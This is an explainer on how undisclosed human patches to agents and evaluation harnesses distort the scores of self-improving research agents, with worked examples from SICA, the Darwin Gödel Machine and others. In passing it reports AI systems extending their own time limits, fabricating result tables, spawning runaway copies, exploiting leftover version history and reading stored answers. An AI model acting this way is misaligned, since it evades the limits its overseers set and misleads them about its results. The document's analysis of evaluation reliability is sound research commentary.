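# Undisclosed manual bug fixes and harness patches between iterations of autonomous research agents

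## Agents that revise their own code, and where people step in

An autonomous research agent is a program that uses a language model, such as Claude or GPT, to carry out technical work over many steps without a person directing each one. Some of these agents design and run experiments. Others write software, and a few of those repeatedly edit their own code and test each new version. These runs can last days or weeks, during which a process may hang, a disk may fill up, or a test may mark a correct answer wrong because of rounding. A person then fixes the fault, often just to keep the run going. If the published account leaves out the fix, readers will tend to count its effect as the agent's own progress.

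### How a self-modifying run works

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) presents SICA, an agent that revises its own code. Its language models stay the same, but the程序 around them, which gives them prompts, tools and memory, changes. The researchers wrote the first version, or seed agent, by hand. It could open files, run shell commands and call on helper agents, but it could edit a file only by overwriting the whole thing.

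In each pass through the loop, called an iteration, the current version of the agent first attempts a fixed set of tasks. In the main run, these were 50 questions from SWE-bench Verified (real bug reports from Python projects), 50 contest-style programming questions from LiveCodeBench, and two custom sets, one on editing files and one on finding where a codebase defines a given name. A separate program, the evaluation harness, sets the tasks, runs whatever the agent produces and computes the score. The version and its score are then added to an archive of all earlier versions and their results. Next, the best version so far writes a successor by reading through the archive, choosing one improvement and programming it. The successor then attempts the same tasks, and the loop repeats. Fifteen iterations cost about $7,000 in model fees.

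"Best" has an exact meaning here. Robeyns and colleagues rank versions by a utility,

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 s)),

where the score runs from 0 to 1. A version that solves a task for $2 in two minutes earns 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85. The harness cancels any attempt that reaches 300 seconds, and such an attempt keeps only half its utility. Because the utility decides which version writes the next one, the ten dollars and the five minutes steer the run as well as grade it, and people chose both numbers.

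One iteration with a published trace lasted just over ten minutes, though others can take about an hour. A helper agent compares the earlier versions and recommends a feature, a second helper writes it and debugs it until its own tests pass, and a third checks the result. Early on, the agent wrote itself tools for editing part of a file. At the ninth iteration, it added one that finds definitions by analysing the code's syntax. Over the whole run, the share of SWE-bench questions it solved rose from 17% to 53%.

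The Darwin Gödel Machine is a similar system with a different rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran it for 80 iterations and let any archived version produce a successor, favoring versions that scored well and had few offspring. They kept the archive and the choice of parents outside the agent's reach. If that barrier holds, an outside reader can infer that any change to those parts during a run came from a person.

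### Two programs called "harness"

Many sources use "harness" for the agent code, and many use it for the testing program. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, begins with a practitioner's complaint that no two explanations of the word agreed. It describes a broad use in which the harness is everything except the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an "evaluation harness" from an "agent harness (or scaffold)". *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of the field by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), treats the harness as a component of the agent, and so as something that a self-modifying agent may legitimately rewrite.

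The sentence "we fixed a bug in the harness" can mean that someone repaired the agent or the code that scores it. Repairing the agent changes what it can do, whereas repairing the scoring code changes only its score.

A file's location does not always show whether an edit changes the agent or its test. Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, a third-party copy of SICA's documentation, lists the script that drives the loop outside the agent's folder but the benchmark definitions inside it. Editing those definitions would change the test, even though they are among the files the agent is free to rewrite.

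### Where a person can edit

A mid-run patch is a person's edit to the agent's code, evaluation harness, sandbox or instructions between the first and last iterations. These patches commonly occur in eight places.

SICA's scores for finding definitions stayed low, and Robeyns and colleagues blame poor data, since some of the names the agent had to trace belong to outside libraries that weren't installed. Removing those questions would be reasonable. But if someone had removed them just before iteration 9, that would have raised the score at the same time as the agent's own search tool raised it from 0.33 to 0.40, and readers of the results table could not have separated the two effects.

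A parser is code that extracts an answer, a command or a number from raw text. SICA's model requests a tool by writing the tool's name and arguments between tags, and a parser turns that text into an action. If a developer notices that the model sometimes misspells a tag and loosens the parser to accept the misspelling, requests that used to fail will go through.

The agent's code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own time, memory and network limits. Raising one of these limits is a routine edit. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that their five-minute timeout may have lowered the first scores, and that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper file editing. With ten minutes per task, the starting score would probably have been higher and the gain smaller. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure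 settings can change scores on such benchmarks by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models.

Scoring code is easy to get wrong in small ways. Anthropic describes a grader in CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, that penalised the answer 96.12 because the expected value was 96.124991…. Anthropic also cites METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which found tasks where the instructions were to reach a stated score but the grader required agents to exceed it. A developer can fix this mismatch by changing the scoring code or rewording the task, so a search of the scoring code alone might miss the repair.

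An edit to an agent's code, or to the starting code people give it, may be a single line. The AI Scientist is a system that proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes them up as papers. In *The AI Scientist* (2024), its developers say they forgot to create the results folder in one of the code templates. Every run that produced a paper had hit the resulting error and fixed it. If a developer had noticed the omission halfway through and added the folder, later runs would have avoided an error that earlier runs had to fix.

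Instructions are the easiest thing to change because they are plain text. An early prompt told The AI Scientist to always include confidence intervals and ablation studies (experiments that remove one component at a time). When computing limits kept it from running the extra experiments, it sometimes invented a whole table of results. The developers fixed this by telling it to include only results it had directly observed.

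Ecosyste.ms lists 26 outside packages that SICA's agent depends on. The SWE-bench package is one of the 25 without a fixed version number, so someone who rebuilds the environment in the middle of a run may get different test code without having edited anything. The set-up instructions in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* code repository guard against this by specifying an exact revision of SWE-bench.

People also step in when a run has to be restarted. One experiment by The AI Scientist contained a command that launched a new copy of itself, and the processes multiplied until a person had to intervene. Whoever restarts a run after a failure like this makes small decisions about whether the failed attempt counts, which version to resume from, and which leftover files to delete. Leftover files can significantly affect later runs. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair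 advantage by examining the version history left by previous trials.

### Who made the edit

An edit during a run can come from the agent, from a supervising AI that belongs to the system, or from a person.

A self-modifying run is meant to produce edits by the agent, and these edits are usually well recorded. SICA's agent logs its changes, and Robeyns and colleagues published a list of fourteen of them.

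SICA also has an overseer, a language model that looks at a summary of the run every 30 seconds by default. It can message a working agent and, after at least one warning, cancel it. In one published example, a helper kept looping while trying to install a program, so the overseer cancelled it and advised the parent agent to start another with clearer instructions. The overseer was part of the original design, so its interventions count as the system's own work. In a sparse run log, though, a cancelled job followed by a fresh start looks the same whether the overseer or a developer ordered it.

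Some edits involve both a person and the agent. Robeyns and colleagues write that the agent curated SICA's two home-made benchmarks "through manual prompting", which means that a person asked and the agent did the work. Zhou and colleagues' definition of a self-evolving coding agent helps classify such cases. It requires the system itself to generate the updates from its coding experience but allows human feedback or approval, so a developer may approve the agent's fix but not write it.

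How much the author of an edit matters is clearest from a case where the edit itself could be identical. When its experiments exceeded the time limit, The AI Scientist sometimes tried to change the code to extend the limit, where its developers had expected it to shorten the experiment. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, later reproduced the change: two hours became four. (The accounts differ on how well the developers had contained the system. In 2024 they admitted to minimal sandboxing; in the later retelling they speak of a controlled sandbox.)

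Suppose a developer had doubled the time limit instead. Slow experiments could finish in either case. When the agent makes the change, it is working around a constraint that its makers set, and that behaviour deserves reporting in itself. When a developer makes it, it is ordinary tuning, and the additional finished experiments are no evidence that the agent has improved. The developers of The AI Scientist stored copies of all files at the time of execution, so an agent's edit to its experiment code should survive there, but a limit that a developer raises in the surrounding program might not appear in those copies. The developers whom Dharna and colleagues quote call the agent's attempts "easy to spot and patch", and any such patch made between iterations should also be recorded as a human edit.

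### Degrees of disclosure

The fullest disclosure lists, in the paper itself, what went wrong, what someone changed and when. *The AI Scientist* comes close in its account of the reworded prompt, but it doesn't give the date of the change or the number of runs before and after it.

Many mentions of human intervention are more general. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) covers eleven experiments with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and describes its printed prompts as the final versions "after several refinements". It doesn't specify what people revised or whether they changed any prompts mid-experiment, though nothing suggests a mid-experiment change. Similarly, the paper on The AI Scientist reports "manual intervention" in the system's runaway experiment but doesn't explain what the person did. Phrases like "human oversight",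 which Zhang and colleagues list among their safety precautions, are even vaguer because they could mean that people edited things or only watched.

An edit may also be visible only in the code repository, as a dated change that the paper doesn't mention. Readers can find it if they think to look and if the public repository preserves the history. An edit may also leave no trace in any file the project publishes, as when a developer logs in to the machine, kills a stuck job, and restarts it by hand. An edit that leaves no trace is undisclosed. The term is also fair for an edit that only the repository shows, though anyone can check it. A general mention in the paper is partial disclosure.

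Benchmark maintainers can disclose such changes by releasing a new version number. The announcement of Terminal-Bench 4.0 listed new time, processor and memory settings, task repairs, and the removal of tasks that had become too easy to be informative. Readers can tell from the version number that 4.0 and 3.0 scores are not directly comparable. Mid-run patches to private evaluation harnesses usually aren't labeled this way.

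### What is at stake in the claim

The claim that an agent improved itself is a claim about what caused the improvement. Zhou and colleagues ask for a comparison between the updated agent and the agent before the update, and elsewhere for matched conditions and tasks that weren't used to produce the update. If a person edits the agent's code, part of the improvement is that person's work, and if a person edits the test, the conditions no longer match. In a loop like SICA's, an edit can also affect later iterations, because the stored scores determine which version writes the next one. A patch after iteration 5 may change which version iteration 6 builds on, and therefore every iteration after that.

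The edits themselves are not improper. Anthropic advises teams to maintain their evaluations as routinely as other software tests, and to revise an evaluation when its grading is unfair or its tasks are ambiguous. If a team finds a faulty grader at iteration 5 and leaves it alone to keep the run untouched, the remaining fifteen scores will be wrong. Fixing the grader is better, provided that the paper reports the fix. A paper may omit an intervention simply because the person who made it, for example by restarting a stuck job, never thought of it as part of the experiment.

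## How a repair to the test changes the agent's score

An agent's score can rise from 28% to 40% without any change to the agent if someone repairs the grading program. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), an audit of a widely used agent benchmark, explains that this happens because the evaluation harness is software and the score is one of its outputs.

### Splitting a change in score

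Write the measured score as

Y = S(a, h) + e,

where a is the version of the agent and h is the version of the evaluation harness, including the sandbox's limits and the wording of the tasks. S(a, h) is the average score that this pair would get over many runs, and e is the luck of one run. Luck matters because language models don't answer the same way every time. Zhang and colleagues, for example, ran all the models in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that leaves the output partly to chance.

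If a project moves from agent a₀ and harness h₀ to agent a₁ and harness h₁, the change in S is the sum of three terms:

agent's effect = S(a₁, h₀) − S(a₀, h₀)

harness's effect = S(a₀, h₁) − S(a₀, h₀)

interaction = S(a₁, h₁) − S(a₁, h₀) − S(a₀, h₁) + S(a₀, h₀)

Suppose an agent solves 20 of 50 tasks, but the parser can't read six of the correct answers, perhaps because the agent writes a unit after the number. The agent scores 14 out of 50, or 28%. After someone fixes the parser, the same agent scores 20, or 40%. The gain of 12 percentage points comes entirely from the change to the harness.

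In a self-modifying run the agent usually changes too. Say its successor solves 25 tasks but wraps its answers in longer explanations, so that the old parser loses ten of them. The four possible scores are:

| | Old parser | Repaired parser |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent (solves 20) | 28% | 40% |
| New agent (solves 25) | 30% | 50% |

If a project introduces the fix and the new agent together, its published score rises from 28% to 50%. Of those 22 points, two are the agent's effect, twelve are the harness's effect and eight are interaction. The new agent scores two points higher than the old one under the old parser and ten points higher under the repaired parser. Most readers want the ten-point difference, because the repaired parser counts what the test was supposed to count. Measuring it requires testing both agents with the repaired parser, and a project that only ever runs the newest agent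 on the newest harness has only the 28% and 50% scores.

Repairing the test can also erase an agent's gain. An agent that rewrites its own code might start printing answers in the one format the faulty parser accepts. Its score would rise from 28% to 40% even though it solved the same 20 tasks as before. Once someone fixed the parser, the old version would also score 40%, and the gain would disappear.

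In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited a public leaderboard that had recorded ungraded attempts as failures. On an airline customer-service test, the grader had run on 98% of one agent's attempts but only 51% of another's. Grading the remaining attempts raised the second agent's score substantially but barely changed the first's.

The split doesn't separate the agent's own edits to its code from a person's edits, because both are changes in a. Such edits could affect the score a lot. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which counts agent code as part of the harness, cites independent tests on SWE-bench Verified in which different agent code changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. If a developer wrote some of the agent's code during a self-modifying run, holding the harness fixed won't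 reveal it.

### Old scores in the archive

A repair can also make a new agent's score incomparable with those of versions already in the archive. Suppose an earlier version solved 22 of 50 tasks, but the faulty parser read only 15 of its correct answers, so the archive lists it at 30%. The current version solves 20 tasks and enters the archive after the repair, at 40%. The weaker version now ranks ten points above the stronger one. *Position* (2026), which draws on the building of a 3,700-line evaluation harness for research agents, warns that without version labels, analysis scripts silently compare scores from incompatible tests.

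In SICA, Robeyns and colleagues give score a weight of 0.5 in the utility that decides which version of the agent writes the next one. If these 50 tasks were the whole test, a ten-point difference in score would change the utility by 0.05, as much as saving $2 or one minute on every task. Unless the older version was that much cheaper or faster, the loop would build on the newer, weaker version.

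DGM draws its parents at random, with a weight for each agent in the archive. An agent with score α (from 0 to 1) and n children that can still edit code gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

With correct scores of 44% and 40% and equal numbers of children, the older agent's weight would be about 1.3 times the newer one's. With recorded scores of 30% and 40%, the newer agent's weight is about 2.3 times the older one's. The curve is steep in this range, so the parser fix in the first example, from 28% to 40%, would by itself multiply an agent's weight by 2.7. DGM still gives the older agent some chance of being a parent, so the search can return to it later. Under SICA's rule, the search can return to the older agent only if that agent ranks first, which won't happen unless someone corrects the scores.

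The choice of parent seems to matter a lot for the final score. DGM's best agent reached 50.0% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0% for the seed agent. When Zhang and colleagues made the system always pick the best-scoring agent as the parent, as SICA does, it reached only 39.7%. This comparison didn't test harness faults, and it appears to rest on one run of each kind.

The obvious remedy is to re-score the archived versions with the repaired harness. After a parser fix, this costs little if the project saved the agents' raw answers, because the new parser can read them without running any agent. After an increase in the time limit, the agents have to attempt the tasks again. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350. About 51% of the agents their system generated could still edit code, or some 41 agents over 80 iterations. Re-scoring them would cost roughly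 $14,000, when the original run cost about $22,000. A team might therefore fix the fault and continue without re-scoring.

Re-scoring can also go wrong. Liu found a re-grading command that misread four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error. Even a perfect re-scoring only corrects the archive from that moment on. The archive still contains the agents that descended from the wrong parent and lacks the ones that a better parent would have produced. Only a rerun from the start, with all repairs in place, removes that effect.

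### Hidden successes, false successes and crashes

The faulty parser in these examples hides success, so repairing it raises the score. In an ordinary test the fault only makes the score too low, but in a loop it can also cause a good change to be discarded. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops that automatically rewrote prompts for contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. One rewritten prompt asked for a list of findings, but the scoring script expected a single object and crashed when the agent returned a list of correct classifications. Depending on the set-up, a crash like that either stopped the whole process or gave the prompt a score of zero. After a zero, the loop went back to the older prompt, and a reader who sees only the surviving versions would never learn that a better one had existed.

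Other faults credit the agent with successes it didn't earn, so repairing them lowers the score. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that defects in SWE-bench's parser had let 79 wrong patches count as passes on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that both SICA and DGM used. (A "patch" here is an agent's proposed bug fix, not an edit by the researchers.) Those 79 came from coding agents in general, so the figure doesn't show whether SICA's or DGM's scores were too high. *Position* reports a cruder case in which two parts of its harness gave the same value different meanings, so the harness recorded every script failure as a success. The ordinary software tests passed, and only a close search of the database revealed the fault.

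If a team repairs a false-success fault halfway through a run, the published curve will understate the agent's progress. Suppose the agent improves from solving 20 of 50 tasks to solving 25, but before the repair the grader was also passing five wrong answers. The score is 50% both before and after the repair, so an unreported patch doesn't always make the agent look better.

A false success does more harm in a loop than in a single test, because the loop builds on whatever scored well. Wahi describes a program that rewrote an AI judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code, from 1 to 5, closer to reference ratings based on those of human experts. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text with no ratings, and the parser filled in a 3 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's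 ratings were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the placeholder as the best prompt so far.

Wahi concludes that a search moves towards errors in its score instead of averaging them out. The evidence is one practitioner's account of his own systems, mostly with small test sets and single runs, but the mechanism is hard to dispute. If one candidate in twenty triggers a fault that adds points, that candidate has a good chance of ranking first. The account is inconsistent about how this incident was caught. The text credits a human audit alone, but a table of automatic rejections also counts it. If a person did catch it, that person also chose which prompt the loop would continue from, and a full account of the run should include that choice.

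A search can select for luck in the same way. Zhang and colleagues ran their search on 50 tasks from Polyglot, a coding benchmark in several programming languages. The best agent scored 38.0% on those tasks but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The seed agent had scored 14.0% on the 50 tasks and 14.2% on the full set, so the 50 were not easier in general. Some of the seven-point drop may be sampling error, and some is probably because the search picked the highest of many noisy scores or fitted the agent to the tasks it was tested on.

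Crashes need separate treatment because they may leave no score at all. DGM discards any new agent that fails to compile or can no longer edit code, and it discarded nearly half of them. Most were presumably broken, but if a sandbox ran out of memory while testing a sound agent, the result could look much the same and the branch would end. If a developer then raised the memory limit, every later agent would be tested with memory that the discarded one didn't have. It may also be hard to tell at the time how much a lost branch matters. DGM's best agent descended from two versions, at iterations 4 and 56, that had scored lower than their parents. If either had crashed for an unrelated reason, the run would have lost its eventual best agent, though the discarded version would have seemed mediocre.

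### One answer at a threshold

Testing every agent on hundreds of tasks is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues tested in stages. On SWE-bench, each new DGM agent first attempted ten tasks to check that it could still edit code. If it could, it attempted 50 more. An agent that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive then attempted another 140.

Forty percent of 60 is 24, so an agent with 24 correct answers stays at the second stage and an agent with 25 can move up. If a parser loses one of an agent's 25 correct answers, the agent stays at the second stage, and repairing the parser can let it move up.

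Even a rare fault can change whether an agent near the threshold passes. If an agent has a 40% chance of solving each task, it will solve at least 25 of 60 about 45% of the time. If the parser loses one correct answer in twenty, the chance of recording at least 25 drops to about 33%. The fault can also affect the second condition, because an agent's rank depends on the scores of earlier agents. If the fault lowered those scores and nobody re-scored them, agents tested after the repair will reach the top two more easily.

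An agent that gets into the larger test has its score measured more precisely. At a score near 40%, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 6.3 points on 60 tasks and 3.5 points on 200. The mix of tasks also changes, since 25 of the first 60 come from Sphinx, a program that builds documentation, and none of the additional 140 do. An agent that is bad at Sphinx problems could score higher on the larger test for that reason alone. If the new score then replaces the old one in the choice of parents, an agent that goes from 42% on 60 tasks to 50% on 200 gets about 1.65 times its former weight. So one recovered answer can affect which agents have descendants, although it directly added less than two points to the score.

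### When people look for faults

People tend to look for bugs more often when a score disappoints them than when it pleases them. A series of repairs can therefore bias a score curve upwards even if each repair is correct.

Suppose an agent solves 20 of 50 tasks. The parser loses four of its correct answers and a loose rounding rule accepts four wrong ones, so the errors cancel out and it gets the correct score of 40%. The team had hoped for more, so they read through the failed tasks and find and fix the parser fault. The repair is correct, but the score rises to 48%, eight points too high. Had the first result been 48%, they might never have opened the grading code. Over a long run, a team that looks for faults only when a score is disappointing fixes the ones that lower scores and misses the ones that raise them, so the scores gradually become more inflated.

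Rerunning the test only after low scores adds a second bias. An agent might average 40%, with individual runs typically landing about five points above or below that. Suppose the team accepts any result of 40% or more, but after a lower one they check the set-up, rerun the test and keep the second result. The half of the results they accept at once will average about 44%, and the replacements will average 40%. The recorded scores will then average 42%, even though the agent has not improved and the harness has no fault. If the team also made an edit before each rerun that had no effect on the score, the edit would seem to have helped.

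Nobody seems to have measured how common this is in research on agents. The nearest thing to a documented case comes from *Position*, where results kept stopping at 90.5% of the best published score. The language model kept choosing the same embedding model (a component that turns text into numbers), which limited the score, but the harness was suspected first. The investigation did no harm, since it found the true cause, but it shows a disappointing score prompting a search for faults in the test.

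Scores that look ordinary get less attention. Liu found four errors across two public leaderboards, each of which had produced a believable number. Very good scores sometimes arouse suspicion. Wahi's agents once scored 47 out of 47 on a contract test that accidentally included a case no honest agent could pass. The agents had been reading stored answers, and their score was 68.1% with those answers removed. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score prompts a check. Outside readers have also found false successes in published results, though usually after the claims had spread.

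A team can reduce the bias by deciding in advance when it will check the harness and by reading a sample of passes along with the failures. It would still need to re-score the earlier versions after each repair.

### Reading SICA's table

Sampling error limits what a reader can learn from SICA's published scores alone. SICA used 50 pass-or-fail tasks from SWE-bench, so the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p) / 50), where p is the chance of solving a task. At p = 0.5 this is √(0.25 / 50) = 0.071, or about seven percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

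These figures assume that each version was tested on a new random sample of tasks. SICA's tasks stayed the same, so random variation between runs is probably smaller. For example, an agent that always solves the same 25 tasks and never solves the others would score 50% every time. Seven points is therefore an upper estimate of the noise between runs, but it is still the right estimate of how far the score might be from the agent's score on other tasks of the same kind.

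An agent that attempts each of the 50 tasks once, and either passes or fails, can only score an even percentage, yet the published table has scores of 17%, 27%, 47% and 53%. The paper doesn't explain this. Repeated attempts or a few missing results would account for it, and either would change the standard error somewhat.

The scores move a lot between iterations. From version 8 to version 9 they go from 27% to 47%, and from version 13 to version 14 from 27% to 53%. But neighbouring rows in the table are often not parent and child, and Robeyns and colleagues don't list the parents. Applying their utility formula to the averages in their table, with equal weight for the four benchmarks, gives these estimates:

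| Version | Main change, as listed | SWE-bench score | Change from previous row | Likely parent and its score | Change from likely parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Simpler tests for an editing tool | 38% | +16 | Version 3, 22% | +16 |
| 9 | Definition finder based on syntax | 47% | +20 | Version 6, 37% | +10 |
| 13 | Shorter summaries of edits | 27% | −17 | Version 12, 44% | −17 |
| 14 | Faster definition finder | 53% | +26 | Version 12, 44% | +9 |

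The estimates are rough because some versions nearly tie. Version 4 may have come from version 1, which scored 14%, and version 9 from version 8, which scored 27%. Version 14 may have come from version 10, which scored 46%, and its gain would then be seven points rather than nine. Version 13 is very unlikely to be version 14's parent because its utility was clearly lower.

SICA's biggest jump in score came after version 13 broke, when the search went back to an earlier version and tried something else, producing version 14. Reading the results row by row could give the impression that someone had stepped in to repair the agent. Version 14 scored seven to nine points higher than its likely parent, a gain of less than one standard error of the difference. The rise over the whole run, from 17% to 53%, is about four standard errors, much larger than the noise even allowing for some luck in picking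 the highest score.

Version 4 is harder to explain. It gained at least 16 points on SWE-bench, but its listed change simplified some tests to make the code easier to maintain. Its average cost per task rose from $1.84 in version 3 to $2.70, so perhaps it was working longer on each problem. Its LiveCodeBench score fell ten points from version 3. Nothing suggests that anyone patched SICA's harness at that point. But a useful edit by the agent, a lucky run, a looser parser or a longer time limit could each have produced the 38%, and the table of scores isn't enough to distinguish between them.

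## Projects that published a record of human edits

Unlike SICA's table of scores, an intervention record lists what people did during a run and, ideally, when and why. Five projects published such a record, or something close to one, in 2026. Their agents designed an image classifier, simulated metal surfaces, wrote papers from public data, processed microscope images and operated a mass spectrometer. None of these agents rewrites its own code over many generations as SICA does, but for each, readers still need to know how much people contributed to the result. The people who ran each project also wrote its record, so an outside reader can best check it by comparing one part of the paper with another.

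### Nine entries in ten weeks

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave one language model a research brief and let it design an image classifier for about ten weeks. The agent submitted roughly 150 training jobs to a shared cluster and used some 2,400 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). The classifier was a vision transformer, a common type that usually compares different places in an image, but this one had to compare channels, the separate feature maps that a network computes. Safdar and Saadeldin chose this unfamiliar problem so that the agent couldn't fall back on standard recipes.

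The agent tested one change at a time. It wrote down its reasons, edited the code or settings, submitted a job and ended its turn. When the job finished, the agent kept the change if it beat the best version so far, and otherwise reverted it. Phase 1 and its continuation, Phase 1b, used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Phase 2 used CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and Phase 3 used the much larger ImageNet-1K.

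Safdar and Saadeldin call their table of human interventions complete. It has nine entries:

| When | What people did |
|---|---|
| Start of Phase 1 | Issued the brief, the budget and the working rules |
| During Phase 1 | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job |
| Between 1 and 1b | Gave it access to published papers, allowed code changes and required it to ground its ideas in prior work |
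| Between 1b and 2 | Allowed a larger network, moved to harder images and told it to re-tune its training settings |
| During Phase 2 | Told it to put structural changes ahead of tuning |
| During Phase 2 | Made it read its full log at the start of each session and introduced a summary document |
| Between 2 and 3 | Required bold ideas and offered a menu of five example directions |
| Start of Phase 3 | Switched to ImageNet-1K |
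| End of Phase 3 | Stopped the project |

Safdar and Saadeldin maintain that all of these were strategic and that the agent made every tactical decision, meaning it chose hypotheses, edited settings, wrote code and interpreted results. The list of five directions is hard to reconcile with that claim. It suggested funnel-shaped designs, low-rank attention (a cheaper approximation), sparse attention, a mix of local and global attention, and linear or state-space methods. By experiment 8 of Phase 3, the agent had tried a version of each. Only two experiments in the phase improved on the best version so far, and both used low-rank attention. Sparse attention and linear methods had also been in the research brief, and Safdar and Saadeldin report that the agent never proposed them on its own.

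The paper openly describes the menu as an intervention that shaped the agent's direction. Working from the menu, the agent adapted a published low-rank method called Linformer and decided where in the network to put it and how large to make it. The two improvements together raised accuracy only from 77.65% to 77.91%, which could be noise because each experiment had only one training run. People didn't pick any individual experiment in Phase 3, but they wrote much of the list that the agent picked from, so they did at least part of the "hypothesis selection".

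The instruction to re-tune the training settings probably mattered more for the scores. In Phase 1 the agent had found that two common training techniques, label smoothing and mixing images together, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 they raised it by 0.30 and 0.77 points, which together make up just over half of Phase 2's total gain of 2.03 points. Safdar and Saadeldin say that the agent re-checked its old settings only after an explicit human nudge. The person didn't name a technique or a value, but because they prompted the re-check, the agent doesn't deserve credit for the whole gain.

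Most of the project's progress can't have come from these edits to the brief, because they were made after the first experiment. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 27 points, from 69.67% to 96.59%, and that experiment contributed 21.4 of them. But the list of experiments classes it as a change of settings, not code, which suggests that the human-written starting code already contained the missing component and the agent switched it on. Only two of the 42 experiments in Phase 1 changed any code.

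The table also omits several fixes that appear elsewhere in the paper. An appendix describes a script that blocked training on the cluster's login computer, another that simplified the job queue's status messages, and cuts to what the agent had to re-read when it hit its provider's rate limits. Safdar and Saadeldin also estimate one to two hours a day of oversight during active phases, including unblocking the agent when it got stuck. If every day of the ten weeks was active, the total would be 70 to 140 hours.

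Most of this is infrastructure work, such as blocking the login computer, which doesn't make a classifier more accurate. The table omits a more serious edit that affected the research itself. At some point the team seems to have removed the fixed template in which the agent recorded each experiment, to save on text processing. They soon restored it because the agent's decisions had become measurably worse. The record gives no date for this edit and no list of the experiments it affected.

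The earliest listed experiment in Phase 2 scored 84.11%, 2.77 points above the baseline and higher than any experiment listed after it in that phase. Under the project's own rule, the agent should have kept the change, but the list marks it as discarded. Perhaps that version trained for longer than the others, since the phase's final version scored 83.37% after 100 passes through the images and 85.07% after 300. The list doesn't include a reason for the discard or show whether the agent or a person decided on it. The detailed log in the supplementary files may include this information.

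### Whether a bug fix counts as intervention

Safdar and Saadeldin put one reliability repair in their table and left similar ones in an appendix. In *MatHarness*, Fei, Li and colleagues (2026) took a definite position on where such repairs belong. They had a group of language-model agents study copper-zinc alloys, which industry uses as catalysts for making methanol, to find out whether molecules that stick to the surface during the reaction draw zinc atoms towards it or drive them away. Over several weeks the system made 13,679 tool calls and used about 970 GPU-hours, nearly all of them on quantum-mechanical energy calculations.

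People could send the system a message or approve or reject its proposals, but they weren't allowed to edit files directly. This rule is useful for record-keeping because every permitted intervention passes through the system's own log. Fei and colleagues sort interventions into seven categories: initial specification, domain clarification, local correction, goal steering, method constraint, auditor escalation (where a person settles something that the system can't justify alone) and termination. They counted 16 interventions. One set the original question, two changed the goal, and nine approved the system's choices at decision points. The other four were technical:

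- rules for assigning calculations to suitable hardware
- safeguards against killing other people's jobs on shared processors
- a fix for a calculation that kept restarting from a damaged file
- a rule that discards any result above a certain size as physically implausible

Fei and colleagues propose splitting the total human effort into two parts,

H = H_cap + H_run,

where H_cap is one-time capability building and H_run is the oversight that every run needs. They put the four technical fixes in H_cap, because the system stored each one as a reusable skill and the problem didn't come back. They regard the remaining twelve as the true measure of the system's autonomy.

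There is a good case for this split. A laboratory that wants to know how much attention the system will need next year has little use for a count of problems that someone has already solved. Every agent also depends on human work done before the run. If a developer had written the restart rule a month earlier, nobody would have called it an intervention, and it seems arbitrary to penalise a team because the bug turned up late. Fei and colleagues also report the full count of 16, which readers who reject the split can use instead.

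The split concerns future runs, but the paper's results come from this one. A fix made in week two affects everything after it, even if nobody has to make it again. The claim that setup effort shrinks towards zero over later campaigns is also a forecast. Fei and colleagues report a single campaign, so they can show at most that each problem stayed fixed until the end of that campaign. A different alloy or computing cluster might produce four new problems. Safdar and Saadeldin's experience suggests this, since they could fix each failure only after it had appeared.

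The fourth fix was described as technical, but it also affected a scientific finding. For each combination of surface and molecule, the system calculated how far the molecule shifts the energy that determines where zinc settles. A person specified that any shift larger than 0.5 electronvolts be discarded, on the grounds that the atoms had probably rearranged themselves and the calculation was no longer comparing the intended structures. The rule removed eight of 25 results. In 14 of the remaining 17 (82%), the molecule drove zinc away from the surface, which became one of the paper's main claims. Without the rule, the share would have been between 56% and 88%, depending on the direction of the eight discarded shifts.

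The rule may well be right, but it is based on the size of a result rather than on where the atoms went. A snapshot of the system's notes from partway through the project still lists the question of whether the eight were real rearrangements as open. A later set of calculations on formate, one of the molecules, includes a shift of −0.65 electronvolts, which is over the limit. Fei and colleagues use that value as evidence without saying whether the rule applied to it. Whatever the explanation, a person's choice of 0.5 helped decide the finding, so it would be odd to classify that choice as setup.

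One of the nine approvals had a similar effect. Only 21 of the 50 main calculations met the strict test for having finished properly. The other 29 had reached a stable energy but not the required precision, and a person approved them as best-effort results. Fei and colleagues disclose this clearly, but in a total of 16, this approval counts the same as signing off on the initial plan.

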